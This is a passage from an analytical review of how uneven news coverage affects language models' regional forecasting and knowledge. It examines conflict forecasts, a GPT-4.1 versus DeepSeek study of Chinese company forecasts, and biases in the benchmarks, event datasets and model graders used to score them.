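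The models still had far less information than the regression. They were given only three event counts, while the regression used eleven features. The counts covered three months that ended before the 30-day window used in the regression. The question was whether deaths would exceed 130% of the recent level, but neither model was given that level. Nemkova acknowledges these differences and leaves richer evidence to later work, but still treats the regression's lead as conclusive.

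Part of the drop in F1 also comes from Llama issuing fewer warnings. With the counts, its warnings in under-covered countries fell from 210 to about 70, and the share that were right rose from 25% to 30%, but it now missed more than half of the escalations, which lowered its F1 score. An aid agency that can respond to every warning might prefer the forecasts made without the counts, while one with a single team to send would probably prefer those made with them.

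GPT-4o got worse by every measure, and only 19% of its warnings in those countries were correct. Yet in Myanmar, the least covered country, it cut its warnings from 30 to 5 and still caught all three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, neither model caught any of the seven escalations. Both results are hard to interpret with only 30 months per country.

A fairer experiment would give the models the same eleven features as the regression, once with the country's name and once without. If hiding the name improved the forecasts, then what the models had learned about the country was making them worse. If the improvement was largest for countries with little news coverage, that would be evidence for the thesis. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) does something close to the first step. It sets a similar task, with 310 test cases, and supplies 60 days of conflict statistics,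 economic indicators and the outputs of two statistical models. But it includes only Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, which are too few countries to compare results by amount of coverage.

Current systems may not share this weakness. By July 2026, 17 entries on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from databases, including ACLED. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may have an advantage on such questions because they involve looking up data and working out base rates. GPT-4o seemed unable to do this with three event counts. However, the scores combine questions about conflicts with questions about share prices and Wikipedia statistics, so an AI system could rank highly and still forecast conflict in South Sudan poorly.

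### An earlier test in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East

A year earlier, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on conflict in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran from 2020 to 2024. For each month, the models chose among escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and estimated the number of deaths. They did this first from memory, then with a summary of news from the previous three months, two GDELT scores for the tone of events and coverage, and twelve weeks of death counts.

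From memory, GPT-4 chose the right label for Sudan 75% of the time, compared with 41% for Israel. But its average recall across the four labels for Sudan was exactly 25%, which is what a model gets by giving the same label every month, so it scored well there only because that label was correct in most months.

GPT-4's average error in monthly deaths changed as follows when it got the extra material:

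| Country | From memory | With news and data |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |

The extra material helped a great deal in the two countries that get the most coverage and not at all in the three African countries, which at first glance is what the inheritance thesis predicts.

The published figures appear to contain copying errors. GPT-4's scores on Israel with the extra material are all identical, to the last digit, to Llama 2's scores on Israel from memory, so at least one of the two sets is probably wrong. The Ethiopian scores are also the same with and without the extra material on every measure, though the accompanying text describes an improvement. That leaves Iran as the only clear gain, and even there GPT-4 chose the right label less often with the extra material. The pattern is worth testing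 again with current models, but these results are weak evidence for it.

### More articles, higher forecasts

Retrieval usually helps forecasters. Chandak and colleagues found that recent news raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across several models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes search as critical to a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. However, a model may still rate an event as more likely because it gets more news coverage.

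*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 yes/no questions from ForecastBench whose outcomes were known. The models drew on 17.4 million English articles from Common Crawl's news archive. Only 15% of the questions resolved as yes, but forecasts averaged 20% when a model found no relevant articles and 46% when it found three to five.

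That comparison alone proves little, since people write more about things that are likely to happen. But the same model's average forecast over all 500 questions rose from 33% without retrieval to 49% with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The articles made the model slightly better at telling likelier events from less likely ones, but they also pushed its probabilities far too high.

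Lu and Zhang then added five balanced articles on the topic of each question. Average forecasts still rose, by 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the model. Other articles moved the forecasts by the same amount whether they carried the name of a major news agency or of an obscure website. A model like that would give a Sindhi reporter at the canal the same weight as an agency, which is good, but it would also give that weight to the 150th website to reprint the agency's story. The archive makes this worse because Lu and Zhang removed duplicates by web address, so reprints on different sites remain.

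One remedy is to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, though the median won't help much if most of the articles are copies of one story.

Larger models have related problems. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from forecasting platforms, with and without up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. News tended to help on finance and hurt on entertainment and technology. On the 25 geopolitical questions, accuracy changed as follows:

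| Model | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% |

Each question is worth four percentage points, so even GPT-4.1's fall amounts to only three questions. The Brier scores are less useful than they should be, because GPT-4.1's score of 0.40 without news is impossible for a model that was right 88% of the time and whose probabilities matched its answers. A right answer can score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. Most likely, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave its confidence in a "no" and the scoring treated it as the probability of a "yes".

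The individual mistakes are more informative. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model correctly answered no from memory, then switched to yes after reading headlines about a likely rise. Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model working from memory correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. After reading news snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it took the question to be about the show instead.

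These mistakes suggest that news could mislead forecasters in different ways in different regions. In a heavily covered place such as Israel or Iran, a search returns dozens of articles about threats, warnings and possible strikes, and a model that treats the amount of coverage as a measure of likelihood would predict too many wars. In a thinly covered place, the model would find little and might treat the lack of coverage as a sign of calm. It might also find many articles about something unrelated, as with the trucking show, if a Sahelian militia shared its initials with a European football club. Neither Lu and Zhang nor Karkar and Chopra sorted their questions by region, so this is a guess.

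It would be easy to test whether the number of articles causes the regional difference in forecasts. Researchers could take conflicts in Sudan and Israel with similar recent death tolls, give a model one, five or twenty articles about each, and see whether the forecasts rise with the number of articles. If they did, and if limiting every country to five articles removed the regional difference, then the number of articles would be the cause.

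### Forecasters trained on the news

News can also shape a forecasting model through the questions used to train it. Chandak and colleagues used language models to turn news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025, then trained small open models on the questions and their answers. The models produced an answer and a confidence level for each question, and training rewarded correct answers and penalized overconfidence. After training on about 52,000 questions, a model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with much larger ones.

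All the questions came from English-language articles, 248,321 of them, published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets:

| Outlet | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Forbes | 44.3% |
| Hindustan Times | 32.2% |
| Irish Times | 11.9% |
| Deutsche Welle | 8.6% |
| CNN | 3.0% |

The range of outlets is narrow but not entirely Western, since nearly a third of the articles came from an Indian newspaper. If the choice of outlets matters, the model should have learned more about what Indian editors consider newsworthy than about Pakistan, Kenya or Egypt, none of which has an outlet on the list. The test questions came from other outlets, which included NDTV in India and Al Jazeera English in Qatar but no African ones.

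Some of this was due to availability. Chandak and colleagues point out that Reuters and the Associated Press no longer let even Common Crawl collect their articles. So this forecaster learned nothing directly from two of the three agencies that supply most foreign news, although papers such as the Hindustan Times may well carry their stories.

Question selection narrowed the range further. When an article yielded several usable questions, a model picked the best one, partly for its global relevance. A question stayed in the test set only if another model with web search could find the answer. These steps make sense for quality, but they would also tend to remove a question about who cut the canal at Kot Sarang.

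Late reporting can make a region's events look easier to forecast than they are. If a newspaper covers an event weeks after it happened, a question based on the article asks the model to predict something that other outlets may already have reported. Chandak and colleagues looked up the earliest date on which each test question could have been answered, and only 64% of the questions passed that check. They couldn't afford to do the same for the training questions. A delay of a few days shouldn't matter, because their system retrieves only articles published at least a month before the supposed date of the answer. With a delay of more than a month, the model could read the outcome in a retrieved article and be scored as if it had predicted it.

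## Forecasting companies when the missing local news is supplied

None of the conflict-forecasting tests gave a model the local reporting it had missed. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) did this for forecasts about Chinese companies. It compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and China's DeepSeek-R1, then added Chinese news to both models' prompts to see whether the forecasts converged.

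### Higher forecasts from the American model

The study covers 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. The researchers gave each model a company's name and stock code and told it to answer as a financial analyst without looking anything up. Each model forecast the share price and the earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for December 31, 2024. It also wrote a short description of the company, which the researchers scored for tone using a standard list of positive and negative financial words. Both models' training text ended around the middle of 2024, so the forecasts were for about six months later.

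GPT-4.1's price forecasts averaged 2.415 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average real price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan higher, and its descriptions were more positive. Cao and colleagues call this "foreign bias", the opposite of human investors' usual tendency to favour companies from their own country.

GPT-4.1's higher forecasts were also less accurate, with price errors about 12% larger than DeepSeek's. The published averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 yuan for GPT-4.1 and 19.6 for DeepSeek, against an actual average of 19.3.

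Neither model forecast very accurately. In a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad* at a Singapore conference, Zhang (2026) calculated that DeepSeek's price forecasts were wrong by 8.83 yuan on average, more than 40% of the average forecast. Assuming that every share would keep its June price might have been more accurate, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

The earnings errors are hard to believe. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's errors were 1.81 yuan, or 68%, larger than DeepSeek's, which implies that DeepSeek was wrong by about 2.7 yuan on average. But actual earnings averaged only about 0.6 yuan, and four-fifths of the forecasts fell between 0.15 and 1.85 yuan. A few extreme cases or a mistake in the units could explain the mismatch.

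### What foreign coverage missed

Chinese outlets published an average of 26.9 articles about each company between June 2022 and June 2024, compared with 1.7 from the outlets that Cao and colleagues call American. That group includes Reuters and the Financial Times, so "Western financial press" would describe it better. Conference slides by Wang, Cao and Yi (2026), also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, give the example of a company that received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper accounting. A search on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, found numerous articles about the violations, while Google News found one generic article that didn't mention them.

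For each company, the researchers measured how far bad news was concentrated in Chinese outlets:

$$\text{negative news gap}=\frac{\text{Chinese negative articles}-\text{US negative articles}}{\text{Chinese negative articles}+\text{US negative articles}}$$

Fourteen negative articles in Chinese outlets and one in American outlets would give a gap of 13/15, or 0.87. A gap of 1 means only Chinese outlets carried the bad news. The positive news gap was calculated in the same way.

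GPT-4.1's price forecasts were about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's where all the bad news was in Chinese outlets. For good news, the estimated difference in price forecasts was

$$\text{GPT-4.1}-\text{DeepSeek}=4.43-5.12\times\text{positive news gap}$$

When Chinese outlets published all the positive articles, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower than DeepSeek's. This reversal would be hard to explain if OpenAI had simply trained the model to make optimistic forecasts about China. But the difference is small, and by this formula the reversal happens only when Chinese outlets published more than 93% of the positive articles.

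The earnings forecasts never reversed, and GPT-4.1's were still about 0.3 yuan higher where all the good news was in Chinese coverage. Even where Chinese and American coverage were equally negative on balance, more than four-fifths of the earnings difference remained, while the price difference mostly disappeared. Neither the positive nor the negative gap alone had a statistically significant effect on tone.

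These comparisons are also correlational. Companies that only Chinese outlets cover are probably smaller and may differ in other ways that affect a model's forecasts.

Chinese companies also listed in the United States get more coverage in English. For them, the difference between the models was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% for earnings, but only about 3% for tone. These companies are probably few and unusually prominent.

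### Adding the Chinese news

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues added summaries of all the available Chinese articles about each company to both models' prompts. The difference between the models was no longer statistically significant for prices, earnings or tone. Using five randomly chosen full articles gave very similar results.

Almost all of the change came from GPT-4.1, whose price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan on average, to roughly 18.8, slightly below the real average. The result is clearer for earnings, where the remaining difference between the two models was only 0.02 yuan. For prices, GPT-4.1's forecasts ended up 0.8 yuan below DeepSeek's, and given the uncertainty, the true difference could be more than 2 yuan.

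Adding the news removed the average difference between two models. The paper doesn't report the size of the errors afterward, so the news may not have made either model better at forecasting individual companies.

DeepSeek's results are suspiciously stable. After it read two years of news summaries, its average price forecast changed by 0.002 yuan, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about the same size. Asking the original question twice would probably have changed the average more, since the models' forecasts varied a little when the researchers repeated them a week later. Cao and colleagues explain the stability by saying that DeepSeek already knew the news. But a model that knew it should still revise some forecasts up and others down after reading the summaries, and would be very unlikely to write every description in the same tone. A data error is possible,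 and publishing the individual forecasts would help show whether there was one.

The tone results also contradict each other. In one table, the tone score for GPT-4.1's descriptions is 0.01 points above DeepSeek's after the news was added, but going by another table, it is 0.28 points below. The fall in GPT-4.1's own price and earnings forecasts could still be real even if there was an error in DeepSeek's results or the tone scoring.

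It is less clear which part of the news mattered. The summaries may well have included recent profits or share prices as well as scandals. GPT-4.1's forecasts might have relied on outdated figures that the news then updated. That could explain why the earnings difference remained where coverage was balanced but disappeared when the models were given the news.

### Invented companies and other checks

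The researchers repeated the comparison under several other conditions. In this table, a positive number means that GPT-4.1, or GPT-5 nano in its own row, was more optimistic than DeepSeek. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Condition | Share price | Earnings per share | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.112 |
| Chinese news added | −0.80* | 0.02* | 0.011* |
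| Invented Chinese companies | −0.23* | 0.08* | 0.002* |
| American companies | −0.15* | −0.10* | 0.029* |
| Questions in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.079 |
| Web search switched on | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | 1.66 | 0.18 | 0.054 |
| Forecasts for June 2025 | 1.85 | 0.32 | not tested |

The researchers created the invented companies by giving 100 real ones made-up Chinese-sounding names. Neither model could know anything about companies with these names, so a Chinese name alone was evidently not enough to make GPT-4.1 more optimistic. Zhang is puzzled that the models could produce meaningful forecasts for these companies, and suggests that the forecasts may not depend on information about individual firms. The models might have guessed a typical Chinese share price. If so, the test rules out a response to the name, but not a tendency to interpret facts about real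 companies favourably.

The result for 5,844 American companies shows that GPT-4.1 wasn't more optimistic about every company. It also suggests that DeepSeek didn't lack information about the United States to the same degree, perhaps because it had also learned from a lot of English text. But *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of American companies and found that they had more information about the larger ones. If GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both lacked information about a small company, their forecasts could still agree, and Cao and colleagues' comparison wouldn't reveal the gap.

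Prompting in Mandarin reduced the differences by roughly a third. Some of GPT-4.1's information about these companies may therefore have been easier to retrieve in Mandarin. The published Mandarin prompt also included an instruction to use existing knowledge, which the original English prompt didn't, so language may not account for the whole change.

Web search reduced the price difference by 78% and the earnings difference by 74%, as the missing-information account predicts. However, the real December prices were already online when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Unless the researchers restricted the search to older pages, the models could have looked those prices up, in which case any remaining difference would be odd.

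### Missing news or a different reading

The study's main contribution is to separate two explanations that could produce the same answers. GPT-4.1 might have lacked the Chinese news, or it might have known the news and judged the companies differently because of its post-training, which can itself introduce slant, or the wording of the prompt. Giving both models the same news should remove a difference caused by missing information but leave much of a difference caused by how the models interpret what they know.

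Other research shows that models can judge the same documents differently. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, had twelve models assess American company filings in roles such as a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls. The models were supposed to give a neutral score based only on the evidence, but their scores changed with the role. When every role got the same passages, an average of 69% of the effect remained. Selecting better documents can correct a model's tendency to look for gloomy evidence, but most of this bias came from how the models read the documents.

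Models from different countries can also interpret the same news differently. In *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 Wall Street Journal front-page headlines from 1996 to 2022 and asked whether the news was good or bad. The share of headlines that ChatGPT rated as good news helped predict the American stock market over the following months, while the share that DeepSeek rated as good did not. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) reports that Chinese and Western models differed systematically in rating the quality and tone of news.

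Adding text to a prompt does not always correct a model. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models often kept an initial investment judgment despite evidence against it. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes another forecasting bias, a tendency to extend past trends too far, and proposes further training because prompting does little to reduce it. GPT-4.1's excess optimism could therefore have persisted when it was given the news, but it disappeared.

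Post-training could still have played a part. GPT-4.1 might be too optimistic about Chinese companies and also overreact to bad news in a prompt, so that the two errors cancel out. Chinese coverage was negative on balance, with 14.6 negative and 12.3 positive articles per company. If missing information causes the optimism, GPT-4.1 should raise its forecasts for companies whose missing news was mostly good after reading the articles, but the paper reports only the average change. Adding an equal amount of unrelated Chinese news would show whether a long prompt lowers the forecasts by itself.

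Cao and colleagues also argue that the Chinese news was probably absent from GPT-4.1's training corpus. They reason that if the model had learned the news but given it too little weight, its old beliefs would have competed with the articles and some of the difference would have remained. That doesn't follow, because a model can store a fact without being able to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them. When asked ordinary questions without extra reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

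Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed ones. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed. An article in the prompt would help whether the model had never learned about an accounting scandal or had learned about it but failed to recall it. But Wikipedia facts are much more prominent than most company news, so GPT-4.1 may never have learned about many of these events.

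### Two models and one half-year

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 differ in much more than their training text. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1 does not. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let reasoning models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. R1 might therefore have recalled more about obscure companies even if both models had learned the same things. GPT-5 nano, which also reasons, was closer to R1 than GPT-4.1 was, but it is a small model and most likely differs from GPT-4.1 in its training too.

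Zhang suggests that DeepSeek may also have benefited from more contact with Chinese users, and asks whether other American and Chinese models would differ in the same way. Zhang also asks whether foreign outlets cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently. Only the last concerns framing, and counting positive and negative articles can't distinguish between the three.

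Which model looks more accurate also depends on the half-year chosen. According to Wang and colleagues, the main Shanghai and Shenzhen indexes rose by 12.9% and 17.6% in the second half of 2024, so DeepSeek's average forecast was close to the real average in a period of strong gains. If prices had stayed flat, DeepSeek would have looked too optimistic as well, and if they had risen more, GPT-4.1 could have been more accurate.

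Some evidence suggests that human forecasts shifted in the same direction. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, analysts at American brokerages became more optimistic about Chinese companies' earnings relative to analysts in China. The shift was larger where American outlets had missed more of the bad news. Cao and colleagues call this only suggestive because they don't know which analysts used AI. China also abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, which could have changed how foreign analysts saw its companies.

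No independent replication appears to exist. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites an earlier version of the study as evidence of foreign bias but doesn't repeat the test. Zhang finds the evidence convincing and recommends repeating the forecasts on different dates and after major news.

### From Shanghai to Lagos, Karachi and Cairo

The most transferable finding is that the direction of a model's error depends on which news it missed. If foreign outlets mostly report Nigeria's crises, a model might be too pessimistic about Nigerian companies because it has missed their ordinary successes. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) gives another reason not to expect optimism everywhere. It found that models judging financial claims generally leaned negative in scenarios set in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region, and positive in American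 ones.

Much business reporting in Nigeria and Pakistan is already in English, so tests there could also help show whether models miss local news because of its language or because it is local. The Chinese study can't separate these two explanations. If adding articles from Premium Times or Dawn changed a model's forecasts as much as the Chinese articles did, publishing in English would not have been enough to get local news into the model's answers.

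Researchers could compare one model's accuracy with and without the local articles, so they wouldn't need a Nigerian equivalent of DeepSeek. The comparison requires a good archive of local news, and at least one exists in South Asia. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) used about two million Bangla articles from nine Bangladeshi outlets to build an index of economic policy uncertainty.

Local articles might help less in some languages. The language model in *Narratives to Numbers* classified articles least accurately in languages such as Tigrinya and Khmer. When sources in different languages disagreed, the models in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tended to favour Chinese sources and disfavour Russian ones. Chinese articles may therefore have influenced GPT-4.1 more than Urdu or Hausa articles would have.

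Local news can also be less complete than foreign news, especially where the government controls the press, as it does much of Egypt's media. Da, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price*, studied companies whose shares trade both in mainland China, where censors restrict bad news, and in Hong Kong. The mainland shares usually cost more. After China approved its first public chatbots in August 2023, this premium fell by 4.8% for companies with a lot of business abroad, relative to similar companies with less. The researchers think the chatbots gave mainland investors more of the bad news. When they tested one chatbot, Kimi, 47.5% of the websites it used were blocked in China. A test on Egyptian companies should therefore include foreign reports as well as local ones.

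Companies are also easier to forecast from news than floods or wars, because listed firms have to publish accounts and their share prices are public. The flood at Kot Sarang had two Sindhi reports, while the average company had 27 Chinese articles, and nobody regularly publishes data on whether landowners have cut canal banks. Extra information doesn't always improve forecasts, and Nemkova's conflict forecasts got worse when event counts were added.

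## Biases in the tests themselves

Researchers who test language models on regional events usually learn of those events from news and reference works, which are similar to the sources the models were trained on. If nobody outside Sindh had reported the flood at Kot Sarang, few tests would include questions about it, so a model's inability to answer them would rarely lower its score.

### Events that never become questions

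Almeida and colleagues took their events from Wikipedia, and Suzgun and colleagues took theirs from the BBC. In *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia*, Lorini, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2020) checked English Wikipedia's coverage of 458 floods that at least two of three disaster databases had recorded between 2016 and 2019. Coverage was skewed towards rich, English-speaking countries, and was much thinner for the poorest countries than for middle-income ones. They also cite a finding that Wikipedia covered about 78% of terrorist attacks in Western countries in 2015 and 28% of those elsewhere.

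This kind of selection can hide the gap that a test is meant to measure. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly about attacks that Wikipedia covers and 10% about attacks it doesn't (both figures are invented). A test based on Wikipedia would show 60% accuracy both for Western countries and for the rest. With the 2015 coverage rates, accuracy over all attacks would be 49% in Western countries and 24% elsewhere. The regional gaps that Almeida and colleagues found might therefore be smaller than the true gaps.

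Other lists of events have similar gaps. Wikipedia's current events page aims to cover the whole world, but *Between News and History* (2022) reports that 46% of the topics with a geographic link were about English-speaking countries, mainly the United States. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), a list of landslides drawn from German news had too many in Europe and too few in South-Eastern Asia compared with two hazard databases.

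Forecasting questions taken from news articles can also be so specific that their wording gives away the answer, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns. Hardly anyone would ask in advance whether a canal would burst at Kot Sarang on June 4. A sensible forecaster would say no, but one who knew that the question came from an article could guess yes.

### Answer keys based on news reports

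Nemkova's conflict forecasts were scored against ACLED's death counts. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023) calls such counts the "most biased and least accurate part of any conflict report". ACLED does not verify them independently. It enters 0 if a report doesn't say whether anyone died, and either 3 or 10 if people died but the report gives no number. If a district's recent level was six deaths, Nemkova's threshold of 130% of that level would be 7.8, so the number entered for one vague report could determine whether violence had "escalated".

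ACLED draws on more than the English-language press. Its researchers read sources in dozens of languages and give priority to local ones, according to ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023).

It still misses a lot. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), seven freelance journalists logged every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not they thought it newsworthy. The researchers then looked for the same incidents in ACLED:

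| Country | Incidents logged | Estimated share missing from ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 184 | 61–76% |
| Peru | 34 | 56–62% |
| Zimbabwe | 31 | 62–69% |
| South Africa | 19 | 37–53% |
| Mozambique | 18 | 22–50% |

In one month in Pakistan, the two journalists recorded at least 59 deaths that ACLED had missed, and much of the unrecorded fighting was in the remote province of Balochistan. But ACLED recorded 587 events that month, and the journalists' list included at most 71 of them, so neither source was close to complete.

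The omissions can also favour one side. Shaver and colleagues searched Israeli news, government records and the files of campaign groups for attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories since 2000, excluding military action. They found 4,191 attacks missing from three major databases, which already contained 4,516. The databases covered attacks by Palestinians more completely than attacks by Israelis, so a model with more complete information could score worse when tested against them.

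Local sources also have gaps. *Which protests count?* (2023) found that ACLED and another database overrepresented large, urban, violent and political protests in Egypt, while a database built from local sources missed small labour protests outside the capital.

The event data used to score forecasts can also be late. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's African data every week for 11 months. For the week beginning June 17, 2024, ACLED listed 445 events at the end of June and 870 by December. Deadlier events tended to enter the database sooner, and events in countries with heavier censorship entered later. A correct forecast of rising violence could therefore be marked wrong if it were scored in July rather than December.

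Razakason and colleagues say the problem becomes negligible once the late reports are in, so researchers can avoid it by waiting. Waiting is especially important for tests of lag, because a researcher who draws last month's events from ACLED will get mostly those reported quickly, which are probably also the ones a model learns about soonest.

When a test scores framing against news articles, its answer key may reflect what editors wanted. For *Unreported Realities*, Parkinson (2023) interviewed 15 journalists who worked in the Middle East and Africa. One, a wire-service reporter covering sub-Saharan Africa, attracted many readers only with stories that mentioned Donald Trump, and an editor then asked for as much about the Trump administration as possible. A researcher who used those stories as the standard could mark a model down for leaving Trump out.

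### Questions translated from English

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,024 papers with tests in languages other than English. About 61% of the tests used original text, 13% used human translation, and at least 19% used machine translation. Translated questions reflect the interests of the people who wrote the originals, so an English test translated into Urdu still mostly covers topics that matter to English speakers.

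*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) measured how much scores change when questions are translated from English instead of written locally. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions in each language about local topics, using popular Wikipedia pages in that language. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the other questions into English. Depending on the language, GPT-4o's score on the local questions ranged from 22 points below to 14 points above its score on the translated English ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the range was from 21 below to 15 above. The paper defines the direction of the difference in two opposite ways, so the size of each gap is more certain than which set of questions scored higher.

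These differences nearly cancelled out across languages, and the eleven models ranked in the same order on both sets. Translated questions may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they can give a badly wrong estimate of a model's knowledge of a particular place.

Questions written locally can still vary in difficulty between languages. Models got their second-highest average score in Tagalog, probably because its writers had set easier questions. Among the local questions, the Bengali ones ranked 26th for ease when models answered in Bengali and 4th when they answered in English. Urdu and Hindi questions also became relatively easier in English. Models' poor command of these three languages seems to have been a bigger problem than difficult questions, at least in models from early 2025 or before.

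Wu and colleagues found that a local test matched human judgments better than translations of an English general-knowledge test, but only in Chinese. They compared how 30 models ranked on several tests with how users ranked them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The correlation was 0.68 for the local test, which was made from Chinese exams, 0.47 for the machine-translated general-knowledge test, and 0.49 for the human-translated version. A machine-translated science test had a higher correlation than the local test, at 0.82. Local questions may matter most for subjects that differ between countries, such as news.

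### Models that mark the answers

When language models grade answers, their marks depend partly on the language of the answer. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest marks, and those in English and several other Western European languages the lowest. The spread was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

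With a single pass mark, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The usual check on a grader misses this because it only tests whether the grader picks the better of two answers in the same language. Graders often did so more than 90% of the time but still graded far more leniently in some languages than in others.

Such a grader could hide a model's weakness in Hindi by scoring its Hindi answers too high. If the leniency extends to Bangla, it might also explain part of the advantage that Hasan and colleagues found for Bangla answers over English ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when graders had to choose between an English answer and one in another language, their accuracy depended strongly on the region the other language came from.

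Exact-match scoring avoids lenient grading but can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly gave its English answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so it appeared to do 24 points better on local questions in the local language than in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of their comparisons between languages.

Where a grading model was developed may also affect the scores it gives. *Geopolitical Parallax* used embedding models from Chinese and Western developers to train simple classifiers on 658 articles that people had rated for qualities such as fluency and subjectivity. For machine-written passages about Palestine, the classifiers built on Western models gave a probability of subjectivity that was on average about 11 percentage points higher than those built on Chinese models. The classifiers built on Chinese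 models gave higher scores for novelty and descriptiveness.

This is only indirect evidence about graders, because no chatbot did any grading. The Chinese group also included much larger models, so size could explain some of the difference. The study's other comparison is weaker still, because the Chinese models scored articles about the United States while the Western models scored articles about China.

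### A test that could isolate inheritance

A better experiment would vary the region of the event, the language of the question, and the language of any reports the model reads before answering. It could compare floods in Sindh and Bavaria, with questions in English or the local language (Sindhi or German). The model would read English reports, local-language reports or none. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

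The floods should be of the same type and size, and researchers should find them through satellite images or river gauges where possible, so that unreported floods can be included. Matched events can still get very different amounts of attention, which the experiment needs. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) estimated that a North American airline's crash drew about 47 times as many views on English Wikipedia as an African airline's crash with the same number of deaths. On Spanish Wikipedia, crashes of Latin American airlines drew the most views.

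Local experts would establish what happened, write the questions and grade the answers without knowing which reports the model had read. Each region would need several experts with different loyalties, because a landowner's friends and a farmers' union might disagree about who cut a canal bank.

For questions in a given language, let *A*(*r*, *s*) be the model's accuracy on events in region *r* after reading reports in language *s*. The inherited effect is then a difference of differences:

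$$\big[A(\text{Bavaria},\text{English})-A(\text{Sindh},\text{English})\big]-\big[A(\text{Bavaria},\text{local})-A(\text{Sindh},\text{local})\big]$$

This is how much the regional gap shrinks when local reports replace English ones. All the accuracies in this table are invented:

| Question | Reports supplied | Bavaria | Sindh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| English | English | 85% | 50% | 35 |
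| English | Local | 88% | 78% | 10 |
| Local language | None | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| Local language | English | 82% | 40% | 42 |
| Local language | Local | 86% | 68% | 18 |

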